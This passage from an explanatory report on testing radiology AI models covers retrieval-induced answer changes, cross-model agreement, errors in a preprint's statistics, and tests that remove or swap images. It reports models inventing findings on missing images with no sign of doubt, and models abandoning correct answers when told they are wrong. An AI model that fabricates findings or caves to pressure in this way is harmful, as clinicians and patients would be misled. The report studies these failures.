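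LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than current models, which may copy less. Models in the audit often gave the right answer whatever the text contained, but LLaVA-1.5 repeated the text regardless of the image. That failure could put another patient's findings into the report for the woman with the adrenal nodule. Idoko and colleagues argue that researchers should test retrieval systems with bad retrievals as well as good ones. A hospital can do this itself by swapping in text from the wrong case and counting how many answers or drafts change to match it.

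## What do single failed cases show that an average hides?

DeepSeek-R1 answered 85 of the 104 questions correctly on its own and 83 after reading the reports from RaR, the multi-step retrieval system. Although the total fell by only two, the outcome changed on 14 questions.

### Fourteen changes behind a difference of two

Published tables often contain enough to work out this turnover. Wind and colleagues give each model's two totals and the number of questions it got wrong alone but right with a report, which for DeepSeek-R1 was six. If six of its 83 correct answers were new, the other 77 had been right both times. It started with 85, so it lost eight. In general:

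answers lost = answers gained − net change

For DeepSeek-R1, that is 6 − (−2) = 8. The same subtraction works for every model they tested.

| Model | Net change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Questions that changed, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-235B | +1 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +1 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Llama3.3-8B | +3 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
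| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | +5 | 22 | 17 | 39 |

GPT-4-turbo and Qwen 3-235B each gained one correct answer, which looks like stability, but their answers changed on at least 15 and 11 questions.

Some of the changes might have happened without any report. In Atlanoğlu and Gedik's test, ChatGPT-5 switched between right and wrong on ten of 100 questions when given the same questions in a different week. Wind and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which probably made such switches less frequent, but they ran each model only once under each condition. They would have needed a second unaided run to measure how often answers changed on their own.

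DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with retrieval on the 65 Munich questions. Subtracting its totals for the other 104 questions from those for all 169 shows that its correct answers fell from 63 to 59, and Wind and colleagues report that it gained none. Over the full set it therefore gained six correct answers and lost 12, which could still be chance (P = 0.24 by McNemar's test). A hospital that turned retrieval on would want to read those 12 questions, because its radiologists may have learned where the unaided model tends to go wrong, and the new errors could be in different places.

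### One question, thirty-four models

Turnover compares one model under two conditions. Farajiamiri and colleagues' March 2026 preprint also compares 34 models on each question, because a hospital may change supplier or receive a new version with little notice. Every model answered all 169 questions twice, once alone and once with the same RaR reports. The preprint uses three measures.

Cross-model robustness, *R*, is the share of models that answer a question correctly. The majority share, *M*, is the share that choose the most popular option, right or wrong, even if that is less than half. Entropy, *H*, measures how widely the answers are spread:

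*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of models choosing an option and the sum runs over all the options that at least one model chose.

Suppose ten models answer the adrenal question from the start of this report. Seven choose adenoma, two choose metastasis and one chooses pheochromocytoma. The majority share is 0.7, and the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. Entropy would be zero if all ten agreed, and 1.39 if they were spread evenly over four options. Robustness is also 0.7, because adenoma is the reference answer. If the reference answer were metastasis, robustness would drop to 0.2, but the majority share and the entropy would stay the same because they measure only how much the models agree.

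With the reports, the models' answers agreed much more. The median majority share rose from 0.85 to 0.97, or from 29 of the 34 models to 33. The median entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.13, which is the value when one model of the 34 gives a different answer from the rest. Mean robustness rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

The gain from giving the models a report was uneven. The share of questions that at least 80% of models got right rose from 50% to 72%, mostly because of questions that 40% to 80% of models had got right without the report. But the share that fewer than 40% of models got right also rose slightly, from 9% to 11%. With a report, the choice of model mattered less for most questions, though there were a few that most models got wrong.

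### More correct answers, fewer correct majorities

With the reports, the average model improved, but the most popular answer was right on 149 questions, down from 153 without them. Two questions show how both can happen. On question 2, about a breast tumor, the number of correct models rose from 20 to 33, but the most popular answer was already right. On question 5, about a child's lung mass, the number fell from 15 to 6, and the most popular answer went from right to wrong. Across the two questions, the models gave four more correct answers, but the most popular answer was right on one fewer question.

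After reading the report, models agreed more on a wrong answer for 11 questions and more on the right answer for 95. The largest drop in robustness was on a Munich question. The main text gives the drop as 0.79, or 27 of the 34 models, and the supplement gives it as 0.74, or 25 models. So at least 25 models gave up the right answer after reading the same report. Losing 25 right answers lowers the average over all questions and models by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

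### Totals that do not add up

Other numbers in the preprint also conflict. It reports that robustness moved to a higher band on 45 questions, stayed in the same band on 111 and moved to a lower one on 10, but these add up to 166 questions, not 169. The supplement lists nine questions that moved down in one set and three in the other, so the correct figures are probably 45, 112 and 12. The preprint gives the mean entropy with reports as 0.40 overall but 0.20 and 0.38 in the two sets, and an overall mean can't be higher than the means of both sets. The weighted average is 0.31, which also fits the reported mean change.

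The count of correct majorities has a more serious inconsistency. When the most popular option is correct, the majority share and robustness must be equal, because both count the same models. The supplement lists both for 20 questions. In the condition without reports, it marks the majority as correct on 18 of them, but on nine of those the majority share is higher than the robustness. On the first Munich question, for example, all 34 models chose the same option, which the supplement marks as correct, but only 31 were counted as right.

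The most likely explanation is that the two measures use different scoring rules. The judging model could mark a reply wrong even though it ended with the right option, and the majority share would still count that option as the model's choice. With reports, the mismatch appears on only three of 17 questions. If that pattern holds for the other 149 questions, the unaided scores are too low by a larger margin than the scores with reports, and part of the gain in robustness comes from the scoring.

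Some of the majority shares in the supplement are impossible. It gives 0.12 and 0.06 for the ninth Munich question, but when 34 models choose among five options, at least seven must pick the same one, a share of 0.21. The supplement also counts that majority as wrong, although 31 models answered correctly with the report. The fall from 153 to 149 may be real, but the numbers are too unreliable to support a conclusion from a difference of four questions.

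### The questions that nearly every model missed

Farajiamiri and colleagues searched for cases in which at least 80% of models agreed on an answer and fewer than 40% were right. They found one such case without reports and three with them. These four cases involve only three different questions.

Question 65 describes a patient with a lung lesion, which a biopsy showed was cancer that had spread from the digestive tract, and a second lesion elsewhere. Without reports, 32 of the 34 models chose a metastasis in the chest wall, and one chose the reference answer, a harmless lump of dead fat. Farajiamiri and colleagues think the models focused on the biopsy result and treated the question as being about the biopsied lesion. With reports, four models moved away from the majority answer, but still only one was right. This kind of error is a recognizable danger in radiology, since a patient with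 cancer can also have a harmless lump.

In question 60, a patient with bone cancer develops low blood pressure right after major orthopedic surgery, and a CT scan shows blockages in the arteries of both lungs. When given reports, 28 models chose ordinary blood clots and five chose the reference answer, fragments of tumor. Farajiamiri and colleagues acknowledge that the description contains nothing to distinguish the two. Clots are much more common after surgery, so the 28 models gave the sensible answer.

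Question 59, the most complete failure in the study, is about a boy with nosebleeds and a lung nodule. Its reference answer is a widened vein, but the title of the source case gives the diagnosis as an arteriovenous malformation. With reports, 28 models agreed on one option and none chose the reference answer. Wind and colleagues had earlier found that all 25 of their models chose an arteriovenous malformation. They call this a shortcut from nosebleeds to a familiar diagnosis, because the report explained that a widened vein has no connection to an artery. But the question mentions only a nodule on an X-ray of the spine, so nobody could tell from it whether there was such a connection. Since the title also supports the models' answer, it was probably correct and wrongly marked as an error.

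The radiologist in Wind and colleagues' study also chose the malformation at first, then switched to the widened vein after reading the report. If the title is right to name the malformation, the report moved a qualified radiologist from the right diagnosis to the wrong one, and Wind and colleagues counted this as an improvement.

Question 5 is better evidence that a report can mislead many models at once, although fewer of them agreed. Nine fewer models answered it correctly with the report than without it. A two-year-old has a large lung mass, and the biopsy suggests a muscle tumor. The reference answer, pleuropulmonary blastoma, is a rare childhood cancer and matches the title of the source case. According to Wind and colleagues, most models concentrated on the biopsy and ignored the child's age and the imaging, while their radiologist combined the clues and got it right. So the question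 was answerable, and the reference answer looks sound.

### Would a vote among models help?

If three models each got 20% of questions wrong, independently of one another, at least two would be wrong on only 10.4% of questions, so a majority vote would nearly halve the error rate. If they always failed on the same questions, the vote would still be wrong 20% of the time.

Research outside radiology suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models chose the same one substantially more often, and two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed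 a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The radiology results are mixed. Without reports, the models' most popular answer was right on 153 questions, compared with 148 for the best single model, DeepSeek-R1. With reports, the most popular answer was right on 149, compared with 154 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Giving every model the same report may have removed some of the variety that makes voting useful. But the counts for the most popular answer contain errors, and both differences are small, at five questions each.

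Agreement between models still gives some information about whether an answer is correct. With reports, at least 80% of the models agreed on roughly 125 questions, and their shared answer differed from the reference answer on only three. One of those three has a doubtful reference answer, and another lacks the details needed to answer it. The correlation of 0.87 that Farajiamiri and colleagues report between agreement and robustness adds little, because the two measures are equal by definition whenever the majority is right. Answer length did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With reports, correct answers had a median of 660 tokens and incorrect ones 668.

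A hospital is unlikely to run 34 models, but it might use a second one to check the first, and it would then want two that rarely make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers compare every run of one model with every run of the other. Among the comparisons where at least one model is wrong, they count how often both give the same wrong answer. Repeating the runs helps distinguish a consistent shared error from a coincidence.

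Models that make the same errors don't always share a medical misconception. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that the largest common pattern, apart from overall ability, was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options were reordered, the preference stayed with the letters. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, and the 34 models in the radiology study also include several small ones.

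### How dangerous were the wrong answers?

According to the preprint's abstract, 72% of 572 incorrect outputs had moderate or high clinical severity. Two board-certified radiologists and a final-year resident judged what might happen if a doctor accepted each wrong option as the diagnosis. High severity meant the error could plausibly cause substantial harm, a major delay or risky treatment. Moderate severity meant a limited or reversible effect, and low severity meant the patient would probably come to no harm.

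The figure of 572 matches the number of wrong options in the two question sets, since 104 questions have three each and 65 have four (312 + 260 = 572). It can't be the number of wrong answers, because the models gave 1,477 without reports and 1,082 with them. The supplement also lists four "incorrect" outputs for Munich questions that all 34 models got right. The 72% therefore describes the options that the question writers offered, and would be the same if the models had made no mistakes.

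The share of wrong options that are high-severity can differ from the share of wrong answers that are, because models don't choose wrong options evenly. Suppose the raters label metastasis a high-severity error in the adrenal question, pheochromocytoma moderate and hemorrhage low. Of 34 models, 24 choose the right answer, eight choose metastasis and two choose hemorrhage. One in three wrong options is high-severity, but eight in ten wrong answers are. To get the second figure, researchers have to weight each option's label by the number of models that chose it. Farajiamiri and colleagues had both the labels and the counts, so they could still do this.

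The related test of 34 locally run models did count the answers that models chose. With RaR reports, 21.9% of all answers were wrong and 10.3% were high-risk errors, so nearly half of the errors were high-risk. The test used different severity labels, so this figure doesn't correct the 72%, but it measures what readers of the abstract probably wanted to know.

The labels have a problem of their own, because the three raters hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa is a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters:

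κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The raters' observed agreement was 0.35 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.34, which gives a kappa of about 0.02. The preprint also reports 55% agreement but doesn't explain how that fits with 0.35. When the three raters disagreed, the researchers used the label that two raters shared, or the middle label if all three differed. Under this rule, three people picking labels at random would produce 74% moderate or high ratings, close to the 72% reported.

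Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest that harm is hard to judge without context. A wrong diagnosis matters less if the next test will expose it, and some questions, such as those asking for a list of possible causes, don't lead directly to treatment. Raters would probably agree more if they judged a specific situation, such as a doctor who acts on the answer that night without further tests. They could also start by rating a few dozen options together and discussing their disagreements.

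### What one failure can prove

A single confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way. If a supplier claimed that reference material could only help its model, one answer that reliably changed from right to wrong when the material was added would refute the claim, even if average accuracy rose. A single failure can also suggest a mechanism to test, such as a biopsy result causing the model to miss a second lesion.

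A single failed case can't establish how often the failure happens. One failure in 104 questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, even if the questions are a fair sample of a department's work. Published examples are even less useful for estimating a rate, because researchers pick them for their errors.

Before treating a case as a failure, a reviewer has to confirm that the reference answer is right, that the text contains enough information to reach it, and that the scoring matched what the model wrote. The reference answer to question 59 is probably wrong, and question 60 probably doesn't contain enough information to reach its reference answer. The reviewer should also run the case several times, because an error that appears in one run of ten needs a different response from one that appears in all ten.

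A hospital can keep its confirmed failures as a permanent test and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or the reference source changes. It should also write several variants of each case, because a supplier may fix the exact example it was shown while the model could still be misled by another case in which a patient has both a biopsied tumor and a harmless lump.

### Scores that count harm

Once researchers know which wrong options a model chose and how harmful each one would be, they can replace plain accuracy with a severity-weighted score. They give each level of severity a weight, add up the weights of the model's errors and divide by the number of questions:

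average harm = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

A correct answer has a weight of zero, and a lower score is better. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Low-severity errors | Moderate | High | Average harm, weights 1, 2 and 3 | Average harm, weights 1, 3 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 80 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

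Model A is more accurate, and with the first set of weights it is also marginally safer. With the second set, in which one high-severity error counts as much as ten low-severity ones, model B is clearly safer. Neither set is objectively correct, so a department should choose its weights before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick weights that favor the model it already prefers.

The score also depends on the severity labels. With a kappa of 0.02, a second group of raters could easily reverse the ranking of two models. Until raters agree better, it would be safer to report accuracy with a plain count of the high-severity errors, and to print those errors in full so that radiologists can judge them.

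## Does the score survive when the image is removed or the question is changed?

If a vision-language model relies on a scan to answer a question, it should do much worse without it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks, with and without the images. They kept the questions and prompts the same in both conditions.

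Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. But these percentages include answers a model would get right by guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on them with the images would still score about 50% by guessing at random without them, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

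The prompts also required the models to choose an answer and named the benchmark, which Asadi and colleagues found raises Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

Their published counts allow a fairer comparison on MedXpertQA-MM (the image questions of MedXpertQA) and MicroVQA (a microscopy benchmark). Both have five options per question, so guessing scores 20% on average.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Gain from images |
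|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 22 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 17 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 40 points |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 18 points |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 19 points |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37 points |

All three models scored above chance without the images and higher with them. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. In these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on either benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much from the images as its predecessor, so at least one developer's models have improved on this measure.

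Some of the clues that help a model answer without the image are in the answer options. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, an earlier Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) picked 175 five-option questions from a medical journal. Clinicians agreed that these questions could not be answered without the image, yet GPT-5 scored 38% without it, compared with 66% with it. The researchers then replaced all four distractors with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5 fell to 20%, the chance rate. With the image, it rose to 91%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. So GPT-5 used the images, but it could also gain points from how the original options related to one another. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models scored above chance even when given only the options.

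### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also trained a tiny text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion parameters), to exploit such clues. They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, the model scored higher than all the frontier vision-language models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

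The small model had a large advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on 100,000 questions made in the same way as the test. The result shows that a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model can read a chest X-ray, at least if the model has trained on ReXVQA's public questions. A developer who trained a model on them in good faith could end up with a product that had learned mostly how the questions were written. The result doesn't show that the frontier models used the same patterns, or that a text-only model can replace a radiologist.

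### When an image fails to load

A hospital system can lose an image between the archive and the model. To test how models respond when this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

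Many of the invented findings were serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing brain MRI, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide or skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named a disease more often overall, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent action. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. A hospital's software could easily do the same if it writes that line before an upload fails.

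Some invented reports were alarming, but GPT-5 also wrote an orderly report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A false all-clear, like an omitted finding, is probably harder for a radiologist to catch than an invented disease.

The simplest protection is ordinary software outside the model, which can count the images, match them to the patient and block incomplete requests. Training can also help. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), researchers retrained ten models to decline when the image was missing or wrong, and the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's scan, and the retrained models sometimes declined when the image was valid.

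An image can also be damaged. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, added increasing amounts of blur or noise to images that Google's MedGemma had originally interpreted correctly and confidently. They found the level of damage at which MedGemma gave confident, correct answers no more often than always choosing the same answer would. At that level, MedGemma still gave an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image and damage, although it could have chosen "I don't know". Some of those answers were right, so the range is not an error rate.

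### Cleaning the benchmark, and what the cleaning removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image. Each candidate model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that any candidate got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied this to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% on the full set to 41.1% on the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.9% to 39.1%. On MicroVQA, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and the three models scored between 15% and 23% on them.

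Deleting the questions that models can answer without the image also deletes many of the easy ones, because a typical history and a distinctive set of options make a question easier with or without the image. The remaining questions are therefore harder, so GPT-5.1's 24-point fall doesn't show how much of its original score was independent of the images.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. With the images, a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 65%. The researchers then delete every question that at least one candidate answers correctly without the images, which removes 400 easy and 200 hard questions. At the same accuracy on each type, the model scores (90 + 120) / 400, or 52.5%, on the remaining 100 easy and 300 hard questions. Its score has fallen by 12.5 points, although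 it reads the images as well as before.

B-Clean also deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed blindly among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those as compromised. Purely random deletions don't make the set harder, but they make the scores less precise because fewer questions remain.

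The cleaning also lowers each model's score because every remaining question is one the model got wrong without the image. If adding the image doesn't change its answer, the model will be wrong again. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because it often kept a wrong answer it had derived from the text. With 240 questions, though, the shortfall could also be chance.

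Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Its value for that purpose is unproven. They report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks, but the two models were only about five questions apart on one cleaned set and ten on the other. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. A hospital would learn more from a model's scores on the full set with and without images, compared with the chance rate.

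### Swapping the X-ray

Removing the image tests a situation that should be rare. Swapping in a different image and checking whether the answer changes to match is a more direct test of whether an ordinary correct answer depended on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight systems with publicly downloadable weights, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions.

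One test starts with X-rays on which a model has correctly reported fluid around the lung. Researchers replace each one with another patient's X-ray. If the new X-ray also shows fluid, the answer should stay the same. If it shows none, the answer should change. The percentage of answers that change in the second case, minus the percentage that change in the first, measures how well the answers follow the finding. A perfect reader would score 100 points, and a model that ignored the image would score zero.

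Gemma-4-26B, the best of the general-purpose models, changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 22% when it did not, a difference of about 31 points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

Overall accuracy did not reliably show whether a model was using the image. A text-only medical model scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of both Mistral-Small-4 and LLaVA-Med-7B. It scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions because the finding was present in every case and it nearly always answered "yes". When cases with and without the finding were given equal weight, Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% on the questions that needed the image, and the text-only model scored 53.0%. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored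 between 50% and 73%.

When the image was removed, Gemma-4-26B correctly declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B still gave the same answer on 64% of the questions it had got right with the image. So a model can decline when the image is missing, but buyers can't assume that a recent one will.

Gu and colleagues ran a smaller swap test on the leading commercial models. In each of 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

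### Another patient's report

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested how eight models classified chest X-rays when the accompanying text conflicted with the image. They gave the models 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, together with text from each patient's record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both classified 83% correctly as normal or abnormal. When the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they kept the original text and swapped the X-ray, both models still gave their original answer 82% of the time.

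We would expect these results from a model that ignores the X-ray. If text alone leads to the right answer 83% of the time, text that points the other way should lead to it 17% of the time. Restrepo and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reversed 66% of its correct answers, but a fall from 83% to 17% means it reversed at least about 80% of them. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

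The test may have been harder than it looks. The paper describes the text in some places as the patient's history and in others as the radiology report. If it was the report, it contained the diagnosis, and the models had to contradict a radiologist's written opinion based on one X-ray. Many doctors would hesitate to do that. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 67% and 68% from images alone, so relying on the text was sensible as long as it belonged to the patient. In a hospital, the danger is greatest in systems that insert old reports automatically, because a misfiled report could then determine the answer.

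Irrelevant text did much less harm to the strongest models. The researchers added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray and a wrist ultrasound, written to suggest the opposite of the current finding. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The older LLaVA-1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, and MedGemma 1.5, a newer, small medical model, fell from 85% to 71%. This weakness has nearly disappeared in the leading models, but not in the small ones that a hospital can run on its own computers.

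The models split the same way on sensitivity to wording. In the experiment with earlier reports, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave almost identical answers to four differently worded versions of the same request, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.96, while LLaVA-1.5's answers varied much more, with a kappa of 0.23.

### Asking again, and objecting to the answer

The best-known test of whether a model will keep a correct radiology answer when challenged is now old. In *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, Krishna and colleagues (2024) asked both models the same 150 board-style questions three times over more than a month. GPT-4's accuracy changed little (81%, 78% and 77%), but it chose the same option in all three rounds on only 77% of the questions.

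In the last round, the researchers told the models that each answer was incorrect, even when it was correct, and asked for a different option. They did this three times. GPT-4 changed 146 of its 150 answers, which must have included at least 111 of its 115 correct ones. GPT-3.5 changed 107. But the prompt told the models to choose another option, so the test can't distinguish giving in to pressure from following instructions. Expressing doubt without asking for a change would have been a better test.

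Newer models seem steadier, although none of these studies repeated the same experiment on them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictions to 40 medical cases. In five of them, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgment while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max kept theirs. Emotional language also affected GPT-5 the most, cutting its score on the study's own index by 39%. But all four models remained equally good at recognizing which cases were urgent.

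Models answer repeated questions more consistently than they did in 2024, at least on narrow tasks. In *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, researchers gave ChatGPT-5 the records and X-rays of 30 dental patients 30 times each, and its answers to the questions about diagnosis agreed about 98% of the time. In the one-week repeat of 100 radiology questions described earlier, two of three recent models changed their answers more often than this, so the dental result may not apply to a broad mix of cases. ChatGPT-5 also reported using the X-ray in 96% of its answers, but this is weak evidence that it did, because models also describe X-rays that don't exist.

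### Changing the options, or taking them away

A model can find the reference answer because it looks familiar, without working through the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 of 100 general medical questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how many.

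To pick "none of the other answers", a model has to be sure that every other option is wrong, while the original question only required it to find the best one. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that reasons should be unaffected because the medicine is the same. People would probably find the new version harder too, but nobody took the test for comparison. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, which suggests that later models might do better.

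Removing the answer options altogether is a harder test, and recent models still lose a lot of accuracy. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models in September 2026 on 2,576 general medical questions, with and without the options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the free-text answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the most accurate, but its published scores and costs imply a fall from about 90% to 66%.

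Some of that fall comes from the questions. If a question asks which of four drugs causes a side effect, there may be a dozen correct answers once the list is removed, and the judge accepts only the one in the key. Comparing the models is still informative, because all of them faced the same problem. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, falling 40 and 38 points. The average lead of large models over small ones from the same company grew from 10 points to 13. A hospital that chooses a small or medically tuned model on its multiple-choice score may therefore be overestimating it.

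A radiologist who has just noticed the adrenal nodule needs a list of what it might be before the second scan, because that list determines what to do next. *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested this step separately in 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. The models worked through 29 written cases, from the first list of possible diagnoses to treatment. Every model failed more than 80% of the time on the list, but less than 40% of the time on the final diagnosis.

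Hall does not say what counted as a failure. If a list failed because it left out one unlikely disease, the 80% failure rate would be less alarming than it sounds. Marc Succi, one of the study's authors, told him that the models can do well "when it's an open book test with all the data" but struggle when information is uncertain or disorganized. Succi also pointed out that a model can reach the right final diagnosis from a bad list, after the patient has had 20 unnecessary tests. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would count that as a success.

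## Do the models know when to leave a case to a radiologist?

A model that can't diagnose a case does less harm if it abstains, meaning it declines to answer, so that the case goes to a person. Most benchmarks score abstention as a wrong answer, as Wind and colleagues did, so a model can only gain by guessing. Radiology's Last Exam originally did the same, but its revised rules deduct points for confident errors.

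### Fifty hard images

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues at the CRASH Lab, which evaluates medical AI at Ashoka University in India, published the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025. Two board-certified radiologists selected its 50 cases from those contributed by radiologists and residents at several institutions. Each case had to be complex and have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. The set has 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays, with no patient histories or answer options.

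An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. In the same year, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored at least 70% on the Japanese board questions with images.

The prompt told the models to write only a diagnosis and not to express any uncertainty. GPT-5 may therefore have guessed on cases it would otherwise have declined, and its 30% score doesn't show how many.

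Three people separately ran all 50 images through each model's ordinary chat website. Datta and colleagues measured how well the marks from the three runs agreed, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. It averaged 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.41 for Grok-4 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude earned almost no points in any run, so its marks must have been nearly identical each time. Its kappa is close to zero only because chance would produce the same agreement, which makes kappa a misleading basis for calling its reproducibility poor, as Datta and colleagues do. These kappas also compare marks rather than diagnoses, so two different wrong diagnoses count as agreement because both earn zero.

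Letting GPT-5 reason for longer hardly helped. Through OpenAI's programming interface, it scored 25% at the lowest reasoning setting and 26% at the highest, while the average time per case rose from 10 seconds to 66.

### How GPT-5 went wrong

Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning the models wrote before answering and sorted the errors into six types. Their examples come from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
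|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | The model misses a visible abnormality | It missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the ureter into the bladder |
| Over-detection | It reports an abnormality that isn't there | In the same case, it described cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalization | It puts a real abnormality in the wrong place | It saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart |
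| Misinterpretation | It sees a finding but draws the wrong conclusion | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Premature closure | It settles on a diagnosis too early | It based a diagnosis on one part of the brainstem and missed Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain disorder |
| Findings–summary discordance | Its conclusion contradicts its description | It described overinflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

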